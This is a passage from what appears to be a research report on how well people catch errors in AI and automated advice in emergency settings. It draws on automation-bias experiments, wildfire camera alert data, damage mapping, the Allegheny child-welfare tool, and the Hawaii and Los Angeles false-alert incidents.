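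In the first experiment, 150 participants each judged three cases. The AI was right in the first two and contradicted the evidence in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of participants who judged it before seeing the AI's assessment gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment.

But after the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong assessment, only 43.2% gave the right answer when they confirmed or changed their judgment. In the other group, 34.2% were right at that step, a difference too small to rule out chance.

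Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's answer. Many of the others must have settled on "medium", which was also wrong because the evidence pointed clearly one way. Similarly, a dispatcher might give a call middle priority when the caller sounds desperate but the software rates the problem as minor. An agency that counted only full agreement with the software would miss cases like this.

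The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. The researchers removed the more ambiguous statements and had participants give their own judgements on a scale from 0 to 100. When the evidence indicated innocence, people who hadn't yet seen the wrong advice rated guilt at 18.1 on average, compared with 28.2 for those who had. After both groups had seen the advice, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others were right in all three cases, so the advantage of judging first had again disappeared.

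The participants were members of the public with no stake in the result. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that laypeople and professionals behave alike in this kind of task, but a judge who has to defend a verdict might be less willing to change it. They also summarise earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In one about pre-trial release, accuracy was highest when people judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment. In another, about food, people who judged first followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it.

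In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, participants interpreted images and then saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. The losses are much smaller than the gaps in the mammography experiment, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to participants interpreting the images before seeing the feedback.

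*Beyond AI advice* favours a more drastic version, in which the person and the AI judge independently and a rule combines their answers, so the person never sees the AI's advice. This avoids the problem Agudo and colleagues found, but it would be awkward in an emergency because someone has to choose the rule beforehand, and the caller may give new information after both judgements have been made.

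### Experts who noticed errors but kept their own scores

An expert's existing judgement may be harder to change. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos alone on 10 aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors that moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

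The experts rejected 44% of these errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They rejected undeserved praise more often (51%) than unfair criticism (40%). They also rejected larger errors more often, at 55% for four-point errors and 29% for two-point errors.

If experts caught 44% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode 10% of its correct scores, review would reduce the number of errors only when the AI was wrong more than about 18% of the time. The 44% may also be an overestimate. The researchers told the experts to verify the AI's scores, and they left 8 of the 34 planted errors out of the analysis because expert opinion was unclear or finding the error required knowledge from outside the video.

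The experts revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Keeping one's own score is the right response to a bad suggestion, although Dong and colleagues describe the low revision rate as a gap between noticing errors and acting on them. Only 17% of the revisions made after a planted error moved towards the error. This caution also led the experts to ignore a lot of good advice.

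Noticing wrong advice is enough to prevent an error only if the advice does not take effect by default. In the video study, the expert's own score stood unless the expert changed it. With a human on the loop, the output takes effect unless the person stops it, so doubting it without stopping it lets the error through.

### A mock fire and a faulty robot

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known experiment in a simulated emergency, which took place at Georgia Tech. In it, 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room while a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The volunteers then completed a survey behind a closed door while the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which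 set off the alarm.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 volunteers in its main test followed a robot that pointed them to an exit at the back of the building. All of them could instead have left through the door they had come in by, which had exit signs. Half had watched the robot make mistakes a few minutes earlier.

Robinette and colleagues, who ran the study, also tested other kinds of failure in small follow-up groups. Telling people that the robot had broken down didn't stop them from following it. Only errors during the emergency made some people doubt it, and even then some headed for a dark room blocked by furniture.

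The result is striking, but it is somewhat weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it seems. The experiment had no group without a robot, so it can't show how many people would have used the familiar door anyway. In the main test, the robot pointed to a real exit, and a stranger in a smoky building could reasonably suppose that an emergency robot knew a better way out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* also reports the researchers' own doubts. The volunteers may have guessed that they were safe, or followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. The dark room result is harder to explain in these ways, but few people faced that choice.

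The volunteers were members of the public looking for a way out, and a resident who gets an automatic evacuation message may be in much the same position. The study is therefore better evidence about people receiving an alert than about professionals reviewing one. If residents tend to do what they are told, somebody has to catch any error before the message goes out.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an online experiment on time-critical medical events with emergency doctors, who are closer to dispatchers. A voiceover took participants through 12 short scenarios, and information appeared on a simulated decision-support display as it arrived. Participants had no AI support in three scenarios. In another three the display only organised the information, and in the other six it also recommended what to do. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The design separates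 showing the facts from suggesting the decision, which dispatch products often combine. A dispatch centre could use the same design with recorded calls to find out whether its staff need the recommendations.

### Are people and AI better together?

Besides knowing whether people catch the software's errors, an agency needs to know whether the two together do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

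| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended largely on whether that was the people or the AI. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

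The Swedish ambulance trial followed the same pattern as the hotel reviews. This is a problem for human review as a safeguard, because agencies tend to buy software for tasks where they expect it to outperform their staff.

An agency may still have reason to keep a person involved when the software is better. It often won't know which is better until it has tested both, and the answer can change in an unusual flood. The law may also require a person to oversee the decision. The relevant comparison is then with a person working alone, and people using the software clearly do better than that.

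Results also depended on the type of task. When choosing between fixed options, people and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. When creating something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 higher, though this gain could be due to chance. Ranking calls is a decision task and drafting a public warning is a creative one, so a control room might get better results from an AI that writes the first draft than from one that recommends a priority. Staff would still need to check the facts in the draft.

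The results varied so much between experiments that these averages are a poor guide to any particular system. Vaccaro and colleagues also searched for studies only up to mid-2023, so most of the experiments they reviewed predate the wide use of capable language models.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a more recent review, found broadly similar results in selected medical studies of doctors working with AI, but did not pool them. In a large randomised trial of breast screening, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI support and 40.4% without it. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, however, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. A single author chose the studies, and the diagnostic trial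 used written cases.

The screening trial's result can be consistent with the mammography experiment, in which wrong suggestions did so much damage. Dratsch and colleagues chose how often the advice was wrong, while the screening trial measured the net effect of a real system on ordinary patients. If a system is right often enough, doctors can follow many of its mistakes and still find more cancers than they would without it.

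### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations are often proposed as a way to help people catch an AI's mistakes, but the evidence for them is poor. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people significantly more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong, with a medium effect size (partial eta squared 0.086). Highlighting the relevant passages made no measurable difference. A fluent explanation probably makes a wrong answer more persuasive, and readers may take it as evidence that someone has already checked the answer.

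Showing the AI's confidence did no better in the pooled results. The Swedish dispatchers also ignored the colour that indicated the AI's confidence. RSNA nevertheless suggests displaying confidence levels as a safeguard in its press release on the mammography experiment, although the experiment didn't test this.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the AI's two best answers. On 122 low-confidence questions, this raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Showing two answers might be worthwhile in a dispatch tool because people got more questions right overall, but it did little to help when the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer matters most.

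Warnings about AI errors seem to work slowly, if at all. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants sorted images by their proportion of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. People working alone got 4% of these images wrong. People using the AI got 35% wrong without a warning and 32% with one. In a second phase, the error rates were 6% for the unassisted group, 24% for the unwarned group and 15% for the warned group. The warning seems to have reduced the bias people absorbed from the AI, but didn't eliminate it.

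The evacuation volunteers ignored the robot's earlier failure even though they had seen it themselves, which is a stronger warning than being told about it. But they had watched the robot get lost on an ordinary errand, and may not have thought this was relevant to how it would perform in a fire. A training exercise should probably simulate a realistic emergency and include the kinds of failure that staff will face. The robot study does not show how long the effect of such training would last.

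Evidence on training is mixed. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. The paper attributes this to training in decision-making and AI, but people at a military academy differ from the public in many other ways, including how they were selected. Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors with AI literacy training were still misled by wrong advice. They might have done even worse without it, but the trial suggests that AI literacy training does not guarantee effective oversight.

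Pay and accountability can affect how much people rely on wrong advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested an alternative incentive scheme on 180 people and found that it significantly reduced their reliance on bad advice. The paper also warns that a badly designed incentive can make performance worse. An example in a control room would be a target for agreeing with the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

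Agudo and colleagues recommend that a second person or a committee settle disagreements between the first person and the AI, but they didn't test this. If two very experienced radiologists each corrected 45.5% of wrong suggestions independently, at least one of them would be right in about 70% of those cases. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because their errors would overlap and someone would have to decide who was right. Having the second person work without seeing the software's output would reduce the overlap, but it would take a trained person away from other calls.

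None of these remedies made people reliable at catching wrong advice. Several brought modest gains, but those that are easier to implement, such as a warning or a confidence colour, showed the least benefit.

### What carries over to an operations room

The general finding probably applies to emergency management, because wrong advice made decisions worse among radiologists, medical students and members of the public, in tasks that have little in common. The Swedish trial's implied catch rate of at most 27% is also within the range these experiments found. The experiments' exact percentages don't apply, mainly because they depend on how often the advice was wrong.

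In these experiments, the advice was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms, in a third of the court cases, and in half of the scenarios where the prescribing software gave alerts. High error rates let researchers show each participant enough errors without using too many cases. If the mammography advice had been wrong only 1% of the time, each radiologist would have had to read 1,200 mammograms to see 12 errors.

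Frequent errors in an experiment could make people more suspicious than they would be at work. In the hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 260 people reviewed an algorithm's scores for job applicants, and those with a biased algorithm changed more of its scores. They reacted to the errors even though about 60% of them, when asked, had not noticed the bias. People would presumably change less if there were fewer errors, so catch rates in a good system could be lower than in the laboratory. The result also suggests that a dispatcher might correct individual calls for months without realising that the software consistently underrates one neighbourhood.

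For some emergency tools, though, the error rates used in laboratory experiments are too low. In Copenhagen, most cardiac arrest alerts were false, while very few of the calls without an alert were cardiac arrests. An experiment that uses the same error rate for alerts and non-alerts can't reproduce that difference, and would probably exaggerate how well people notice a missing alert.

Laboratory participants could also check the advice more easily than a dispatcher can. The drug reference contained the right answer, the witness statements pointed clearly to one verdict, and the video experts could watch the video again. A dispatcher may have only what a frightened caller says over a bad phone line. However, an experienced dispatcher knows far more about emergency calls than Agudo's participants knew about crime, and can ask the caller more questions, while the participants could not question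 the witnesses.

The effect of workload is harder to judge. Lyell and colleagues found automation bias in students doing a single task, though they note that many human-factors researchers think it arises only when people are doing several things at once. Interrupting the students made no significant difference, but the interruption was one short calculation, after which the student went back to the prescription. A call-taker has to listen, type and read the screen at the same time, and may have another call waiting.

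Realism may affect whether people follow wrong advice. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes, and Georgia Tech's researchers expected the same reaction in their experiment. Instead, participants followed the robot when there was smoke in the corridor. A calm test at a desk could therefore make staff look more sceptical than they would be in a real emergency. To measure reliably how often staff catch wrong advice, an agency would have to test them in a drill with noise, time pressure and several calls at once.

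## Observation of systems in use

Researchers in an experiment know which advice is wrong because they planted it, but an agency that uses a system every day has to work this out from what happens afterwards, and often can't. Field evidence has the advantage of coming from real emergencies, but it rarely includes everything needed to calculate a catch rate.

### How people check wildfire alerts

Wildfire cameras are probably the best-documented case of routine human review in emergency management. California's network, ALERTCalifornia, has more than 1,200 cameras, and Cal Fire, the state's firefighting agency, uses it in all 21 of its command centres. The software draws a red box around anything that looks like smoke (Los Angeles Times, *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?*, 2023) and gives an estimated location and a percentage of certainty (ALERTCalifornia). Staff can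 turn the camera and zoom in before deciding whether there is a fire (Government Technology).

One night in August 2023, a text message about a confirmed fire alert woke a Cal Fire battalion chief just before 3 a.m. Crews put the fire out when it was about ten feet across. The chief thought that without the alert, nobody would have noticed the fire until morning, when it might have covered hundreds of acres.

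Pano AI's own analysts check its software's alerts before customers receive them. In March 2026 the software flagged possible smoke in an Arizona forest. Analysts ruled out cloud and dust, then alerted the state's forest service and largest electric utility, and firefighters contained the fire before it grew past seven acres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026), an Associated Press story. In a pilot with electric utilities, Pano's analysts screened out industrial smoke, geyser plumes and dust clouds, according to EPRI's *Incubatenergy Labs 2021 Pilot Project Report*. This screening saves customers work, but it means the vendor reviews its own product, and a fire agency may never learn about an alert that the analysts wrongly dismissed.

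Camera analysts, unlike call-takers, can wait a minute and look again, and smoke from a growing fire gets easier to see. *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022), which describes a system that also requires an operator to confirm each alert, reports that the model usually detected a fire it had missed at first once the smoke got bigger. A missed fire may therefore be detected late rather than never, but the delay can still be harmful on a windy day.

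The cameras have also changed what staff look at. Phillip SeLegue, Cal Fire's intelligence chief, told the Los Angeles Times in 2023 that staff used to monitor several high-risk areas on screen, but now only need to look up when the AI finds something. Watching the screens was a weak check on missed fires, since people get tired and nobody can watch a thousand cameras, but staff who look only when prompted no longer provide that check.

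### What agencies and vendors publish

Most of Cal Fire's figures come from SeLegue, as reported by news outlets. The Santa Barbara Independent's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* reports those for 2024. KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) gives one set for 2025, and SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California*, which covers an announcement by the camera maker Axis, gives another. NVIDIA's undated blog post *How AI Helps Fight Wildfires in California* gives a daily count of detections.

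| Who supplied the figure | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cal Fire, 2023 pilot | 128 alerts before any 911 call, of which 77 were confirmed fires | What the other 51 were |
| Cal Fire, 2024 | 1,668 fires identified, 636 before a dispatch record existed | False alarms and missed fires |
| Cal Fire, 2025 | 915 fires detected before the public reported them | False alarms and missed fires |
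| Cal Fire, 2025, in the Axis announcement | 3,600 fires, over half before any 911 report | Why this differs from the 915 |
| Arizona Public Service, a utility that uses Pano | Notified about 45 minutes before the first 911 call, on average | Which fires the average includes |
| Pano AI (vendor) | 725 US wildfires detected in 2025 | False alarms and missed fires |
| NVIDIA (vendor) | 50 to 300 events a day in California | What counts as an event |

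In the 2023 pilot, 77 of the 128 alerts that came before a 911 call (60%) were confirmed fires. This figure leaves out alerts that came after a call, so it isn't the system's overall precision. The other 51 may have been false alarms, but some could have been small fires that went out before anyone found them. Kuglitsch and colleagues' article in Eos reports the 77 confirmed fires but not the 128 alerts, so its readers can't tell that any alerts went unconfirmed.

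SeLegue counts a 2024 detection as early if it came before a "computer-aided dispatch event", while Government Technology describes the same 636 detections as coming before any 911 call. These descriptions aren't equivalent, because a caller could already be on the line before the dispatch record exists. Government Technology also gives a total of 7,553 wildfires for the year, so the cameras picked up about 22%. The rest weren't all misses, because the cameras can't see through mountains and don't cover everywhere. To calculate the system's sensitivity, Cal Fire would need to know how many fires burned within the cameras' view.

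The two figures for 2025 are hard to reconcile. The first, more than half of 3,600, comes to over 1,800, about twice the 915 that SeLegue gave KBIA. Different definitions of a fire or of an early detection might explain the gap, but nobody has published an explanation.

The largest gap in the published figures is data on false alarms. Cal Fire's 1,668 fires in 2024 average about 4.6 a day, so NVIDIA's 50 to 300 daily events would be 11 to 66 events per fire. If each event reached a person, few of the events staff reviewed would be newly found wildfires. However, the blog post may describe a different period, and one fire seen by several cameras may produce several events.

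The clearest field measurement is of an older smoke-detection model. *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (Dewangan, Pande and colleagues, 2021) describes another team's test of the model on 65 cameras in southern California over nine days in October 2019. Only 21% of the notifications showed smoke from real fires, even after the team removed repeats. The model had been 91% accurate on 250 hand-picked images, some from fires also in its training data. The team didn't report how many fires the model missed in the field.

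Agencies also publish individual successes. Washington Department of Natural Resources' *Wildfire Season 2024* (2024), a report to the state legislature, describes a Pano alert that led crews to an illegal burn pile nobody had reported to 911. The report's account of the cameras gives their number (21) but not the number of false alarms or missed fires. The burn pile alert is also hard to classify. The smoke was real and the visit was useful, but the landowner was there with a tractor and a water trailer, so an agency could reasonably count the alert as a wildfire detection or leave it out.

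Vendors' percentages can be even harder to interpret. KSL's *AI cameras now watching for wildfires in southwestern Utah* credits Pano's cameras with a "90% wildfire catch rate". A fire chief can't tell whether that rate is good without knowing how many fires burned in view and how soon the system had to detect them.

### The analysts' own errors

None of these agencies or companies publishes how often its analysts dismiss a real fire. Neal Driscoll, who directs ALERTCalifornia, told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that human intervention keeps the risk of false positives low. That is plausible, but an analyst can also keep false positives low by dismissing every doubtful alert.

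The closest thing to a measurement is a small test by Dewangan and colleagues. Three lab members experienced in classifying smoke images looked at one image from each of 62 fires, along with the frame before it. Some of the images were taken before the fire started.

| | Three people, on average | SmokeyNet, the team's model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 93.5% | 89.8% |
| Recall | 74.4% | 76.5% |

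The people raised slightly fewer false alarms than the model but missed about a quarter of the images with smoke. If their misses were unrelated to the model's, the model and a human checker would both detect the smoke in only about 57% of those images. The real figure would probably be higher, because both tend to miss the same faint smoke. These figures are for single images, and a fire that keeps burning gives the system and the analyst more chances to detect it.

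The test was harder than an analyst's job in one respect, because participants had only two frames and couldn't zoom in with the camera, while the expert who labelled the images had seen how the smoke developed later. Participants also weren't reviewing alerts, so it's unknown whether a red box would have made them more likely to see smoke, or whether a long run of false boxes would have made them less likely.

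General-purpose AI models do not look like dependable additional reviewers for catching smoke that a camera network's own software misses. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six such models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 224 camera frames, half of which showed smoke. The models detected 51% to 64% of the smoke frames when shown a single frame, and 55% to 74% when also given a reference frame for comparison. Four of them also raised more false alarms with the reference frame. The smoke frames were taken at least five minutes after the plume became visible, so the test did not cover the earliest smoke. It also did not test the software that runs on the camera networks.

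### Damage maps after a disaster

Damage maps are easier to check than smoke alerts because most damaged buildings are still there the next day. *Rapid Building Damage Assessment Workflow* (Robinson et al., 2023) describes how Microsoft researchers worked with the American Red Cross to map damage from satellite images after a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023. People labelled examples in the new images, and the team trained a model on those labels to assess the remaining buildings. This took less than two hours per satellite scene.

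The team compared the map with damage data collected after the tornado. For damaged buildings, precision was 86% and recall was 80%. At those rates, if 1,000 buildings were damaged, the map would mark 800 of them and wrongly mark about 130 undamaged ones. That could be good enough to estimate how many families need shelter, but a rescue team that searched only the marked buildings would miss 200 damaged ones.

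Robinson and colleagues call this a human-in-the-loop workflow, but the people were helping to train the model, which is different from approving each result. The comparison measured the quality of the map that the people and the model produced together, not how many of the model's errors a separate reviewer would have caught.

The ground truth used to check a model can be wrong. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) compared damage labels from satellite and drone images for 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Ian. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels under-reported damage relative to the drone labels. A reviewer who checks a satellite-based map against the same satellite image could therefore agree with the model and still be wrong. For example, the image may not show that floodwater or wind has wrecked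 a building below an intact roof, and checking for such damage would take a low-flying drone or someone on the street.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

The best field evidence that staff can resist wrong scores comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, which Green discusses. Since 2016, the staff who decide which reports to investigate have used a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20, based on county records about the people involved.

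After the tool went into use, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the ones staff had seen. The fault had created something close to a natural experiment with seeded errors, although the errors were accidental.

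Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

The result doesn't measure how often staff caught errors, though. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the model would have given with correct inputs. A correctly calculated score could still be a poor assessment of a family, and staff who departed from a wrong score could still make a bad decision. The study also can't show that staff knew there was a fault. They may have given more weight to other information that pointed the other way.

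The staff had plenty of information besides the tool's output. The caller had told them what was happening to the child, which the tool didn't take into account, and they could look up the family's history themselves. The fault in the tool's calculation did not affect the caller's account, so the staff still had an independent source in the cases where the software went wrong. In Copenhagen, by contrast, the dispatcher and the software both depended on the same phone call.

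Later research suggests that staff adjusted for more than the technical fault. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was 9% when staff made the decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. This shows that staff made a substantial difference, but it doesn't prove that the individual decisions were more accurate.

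An ambulance dispatcher would find it harder to do the same. Hotline staff can read records and consult a supervisor before deciding, while a dispatcher may have only a minute, with a caller who can't see whether the patient is breathing. Many of the Allegheny staff had presumably also screened reports without the tool, and so had their own sense of what a serious case looked like. A centre that wants similar results would have to give its reviewers a separate source of information, time to use it and permission to disagree with the tool. Permission is the easiest to give, but it probably does little without the other two.

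### What emergency staff report

*Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most emergency management agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but that most experts think its use is already pervasive in state and local departments. It gives the example of a county official who published an inaccurate AI-generated hurricane graphic. The claim of pervasive use is based on expert opinion rather than a survey, so it can't show what share of staff use chatbots or check the output. If the experts are right, a ban could make matters worse in one respect, because an agency is unlikely to write a checking procedure for software that its staff aren't supposed to use.

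For *An Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) as Related to Emergency Management*, a master's project at Texas A&M University, Blice, Flott and colleagues (2025) interviewed emergency management professionals and one AI manager. The methodology section doesn't include the number of participants. Blice and colleagues class ChatGPT as "open-source" because it draws on public information, but the term normally refers to software whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. A written policy allowing only "closed" AI could therefore mean opposite things to the emergency manager and the IT department.

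The largest survey here, *A multinational cross-sectional survey on the use of AI-based voice assistance systems* (Möllenhoff, Uleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed 401 responses collected from ambulance crews in Germany, Switzerland and Norway in summer 2024. Respondents used AI or voice assistants occasionally, at work or in private, and none knew of a voice assistant made for ambulance work. Most were fairly positive about using one on missions and expected it to reduce their workload. They wanted it to be reliable, easy to use and fast.

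Most of these answers are about a product the respondents had never used, so they show what respondents expected rather than how they check AI output. The respondents were also volunteers recruited through professional networks, posters and social media, and only 8% were in Norway. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software has been in routine use since 2020, contrary to Möllenhoff and colleagues' statement that none of the AI applications reported for emergency care outside hospitals has entered daily routine.

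The survey team itself used GPT-5 to translate and sort the free-text answers. One researcher then reviewed the themes, spot-checked the responses cited for them, and found nothing that needed correcting. This check was probably proportionate for a small number of comments, but spot-checking the cited responses is a poor way to find ones the model missed.

There is even less research on emergency managers. In *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, Shams reviewed 27 articles and reports and found that most were conceptual or based on simulations or demonstrations. Shams also found that the literature had overlooked questions such as how managers decide when to rely on AI output and when to override it. The interviews with 17 software developers, described earlier, show how people check AI in more detail than any of these sources does for emergency managers.

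### Errors that never enter the statistics

An agency can easily count the alerts that led crews to a fire. It may never find out about a fire that an analyst dismissed or the software missed, unless someone else reports it and staff match that report to the camera footage.

| | Real fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Software alerts, analyst confirms | Counted as a detection | Crew finds nothing, and the agency may record a false alarm |
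| Software alerts, analyst dismisses | Known only if another source reports the fire | A correct dismissal, seldom published |
| Software gives no alert | Known only if another source reports the fire | Nothing to record |

Suppose 100 fires start within view of the cameras. The software flags 80 of them, and analysts confirm 72 and dismiss the other eight. The agency reports 72 detections, the same number it would report if the software had flagged only 72 and the analysts had confirmed them all. Readers therefore can't tell from the published total whether the analysts wrongly dismissed eight fires or none.

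An agency can record some mistakes as successes. If an analyst dismisses faint smoke, the software may flag it again ten minutes later when the plume is larger. If the analyst confirms that alert before anyone calls 911, the agency counts the fire as an early detection. An audit of confirmed fires alone would miss the ten-minute delay.

A wrong dismissal might also affect later alerts. Driscoll told the Los Angeles Times in 2023 that the AI learns from Cal Fire's yes-or-no confirmations. If an analyst says no to real smoke and that answer goes into the training data, the software could become less likely to flag similar smoke. Nobody has shown that this happens in California, but the possibility is a reason to check the answers before using them for training.

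Comparisons with 911 calls have a similar problem. A fire that nobody calls about has no call time to compare with the alert, so it can't count toward an average lead. If the average also leaves out fires that callers reported first, it will make the cameras look faster than they are. Arizona Public Service's 45-minute average could cover all fires with both an alert and a call, or only those where the alert came first.

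Even an accurate lead time wouldn't show how much damage the cameras prevented. SeLegue counts the fires that people never hear about as the project's success, and he may well be right. But some small fires would have gone out by themselves, and others started on damp days when a later response would have been enough. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to compare similar fires with and without an early alert, accounting for wind, vegetation and distance from the nearest crew.

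Agencies could find many of the missing errors with records they already have. The Copenhagen researchers could calculate how many cardiac arrests their software missed because a national registry listed arrests whether or not the software had flagged them. A fire agency could take every fire in its incident records, work out which cameras could have seen it, and check when the software first flagged it and what the analyst did. This check would still miss fires that nobody recorded, but those are probably the least harmful.

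A second analyst could also review a random sample of dismissed alerts without knowing the original decision. Reviewing random footage with no alerts would be much less efficient, because almost none of it shows a fire. Both checks are possible only if the agency or its vendor has kept the dismissed alerts and the surrounding footage.

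## Incident reports of faulty alerts and warnings

Millions of people notice at once when their phones wrongly display an order to take shelter, but nobody may ever learn that an analyst dismissed a real fire. False alerts lead to hearings and published findings that often show step by step how a check failed. Most of the well-documented cases don't involve AI. Official accounts attribute the false alerts in Hawaii, Los Angeles and Nevada to people, conventional software and faulty equipment. These cases are still relevant because a warning drafted by AI would go through the same approvals and networks.

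In the United States, a local official usually writes an alert in a private vendor's software. The software passes it to IPAWS, the national alerting system of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which passes it to phone carriers and broadcasters. The carriers and broadcasters have no discretion to question the alert, as McGinnis explained in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018), testimony to the US Senate for their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The agency that sends the alert is therefore the last one able to stop it.

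### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile during a drill. The warning included the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The times below come from MPR News (2018) and the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 a.m. | The night supervisor starts a surprise drill by phoning the day shift's warning officers |
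| 8:07 | One officer sends a live alert |
| 8:09 | The governor learns that the alert is false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts its first correction on social media |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction through the alert systems |

The drill recording contained the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also the text of a real alert, including "this is not a drill". Other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise, but the officer at the terminal later wrote that he had believed the attack was real. According to the FCC, the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and he clicked "yes".

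That prompt could catch only an accidental click. The officer meant to send the alert, so he answered correctly. TV Technology lists other weaknesses that the FCC found, including the lack of separate log-ins for tests and live alerts. Separate log-ins would help someone who picks the wrong template, but an officer who believes a missile is coming would log in to the live system.

A second officer's approval would probably have worked better. McGinnis says it would have prevented the alert, because only one officer misunderstood the drill. The others had heard the recording and reached their own conclusion, so they would not have relied only on the first officer's word. The day supervisor might also have stepped in, but he wasn't in the room and thought the drill was only for the night shift.

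State officials at first said that an officer had sent Hawaii's false missile alert by choosing the wrong item from a menu. On the day the state agency's top two officials resigned, the FCC reported that the officer had instead believed the threat was real, according to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* (2018). A log of his clicks might have looked the same in either case, but a clearer menu would help only if he had clicked the wrong item. The FCC's account rests on the officer's written statement to his employer because he refused to speak to FCC investigators, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

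The agency recognised its mistake very quickly, as Fowlkes (2018) told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the systems that had carried the false missile alert. Its checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* reports that calls from the public overwhelmed the staff and saturated mobile networks kept officials from reaching one another. Even after the alert went out, a prepared message and a practised procedure could have prevented most of the delay.

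Some broadcasters didn't relay the false warning because they hadn't set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. McGinnis treats this as a problem to fix, which is reasonable because a real missile warning can't wait for someone at each radio station to approve it. But automatic forwarding also removes a point where a false alert might stop.

### The Los Angeles County evacuation alert

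On 9 January 2025, while several wildfires were burning, Los Angeles County sent an alert meant for people near one of them, the Kenneth Fire, to nearly 10 million people. The operators seem to have done everything right. They had selected the correct area in software from the company Genasys before sending the alert at 3:56 p.m.

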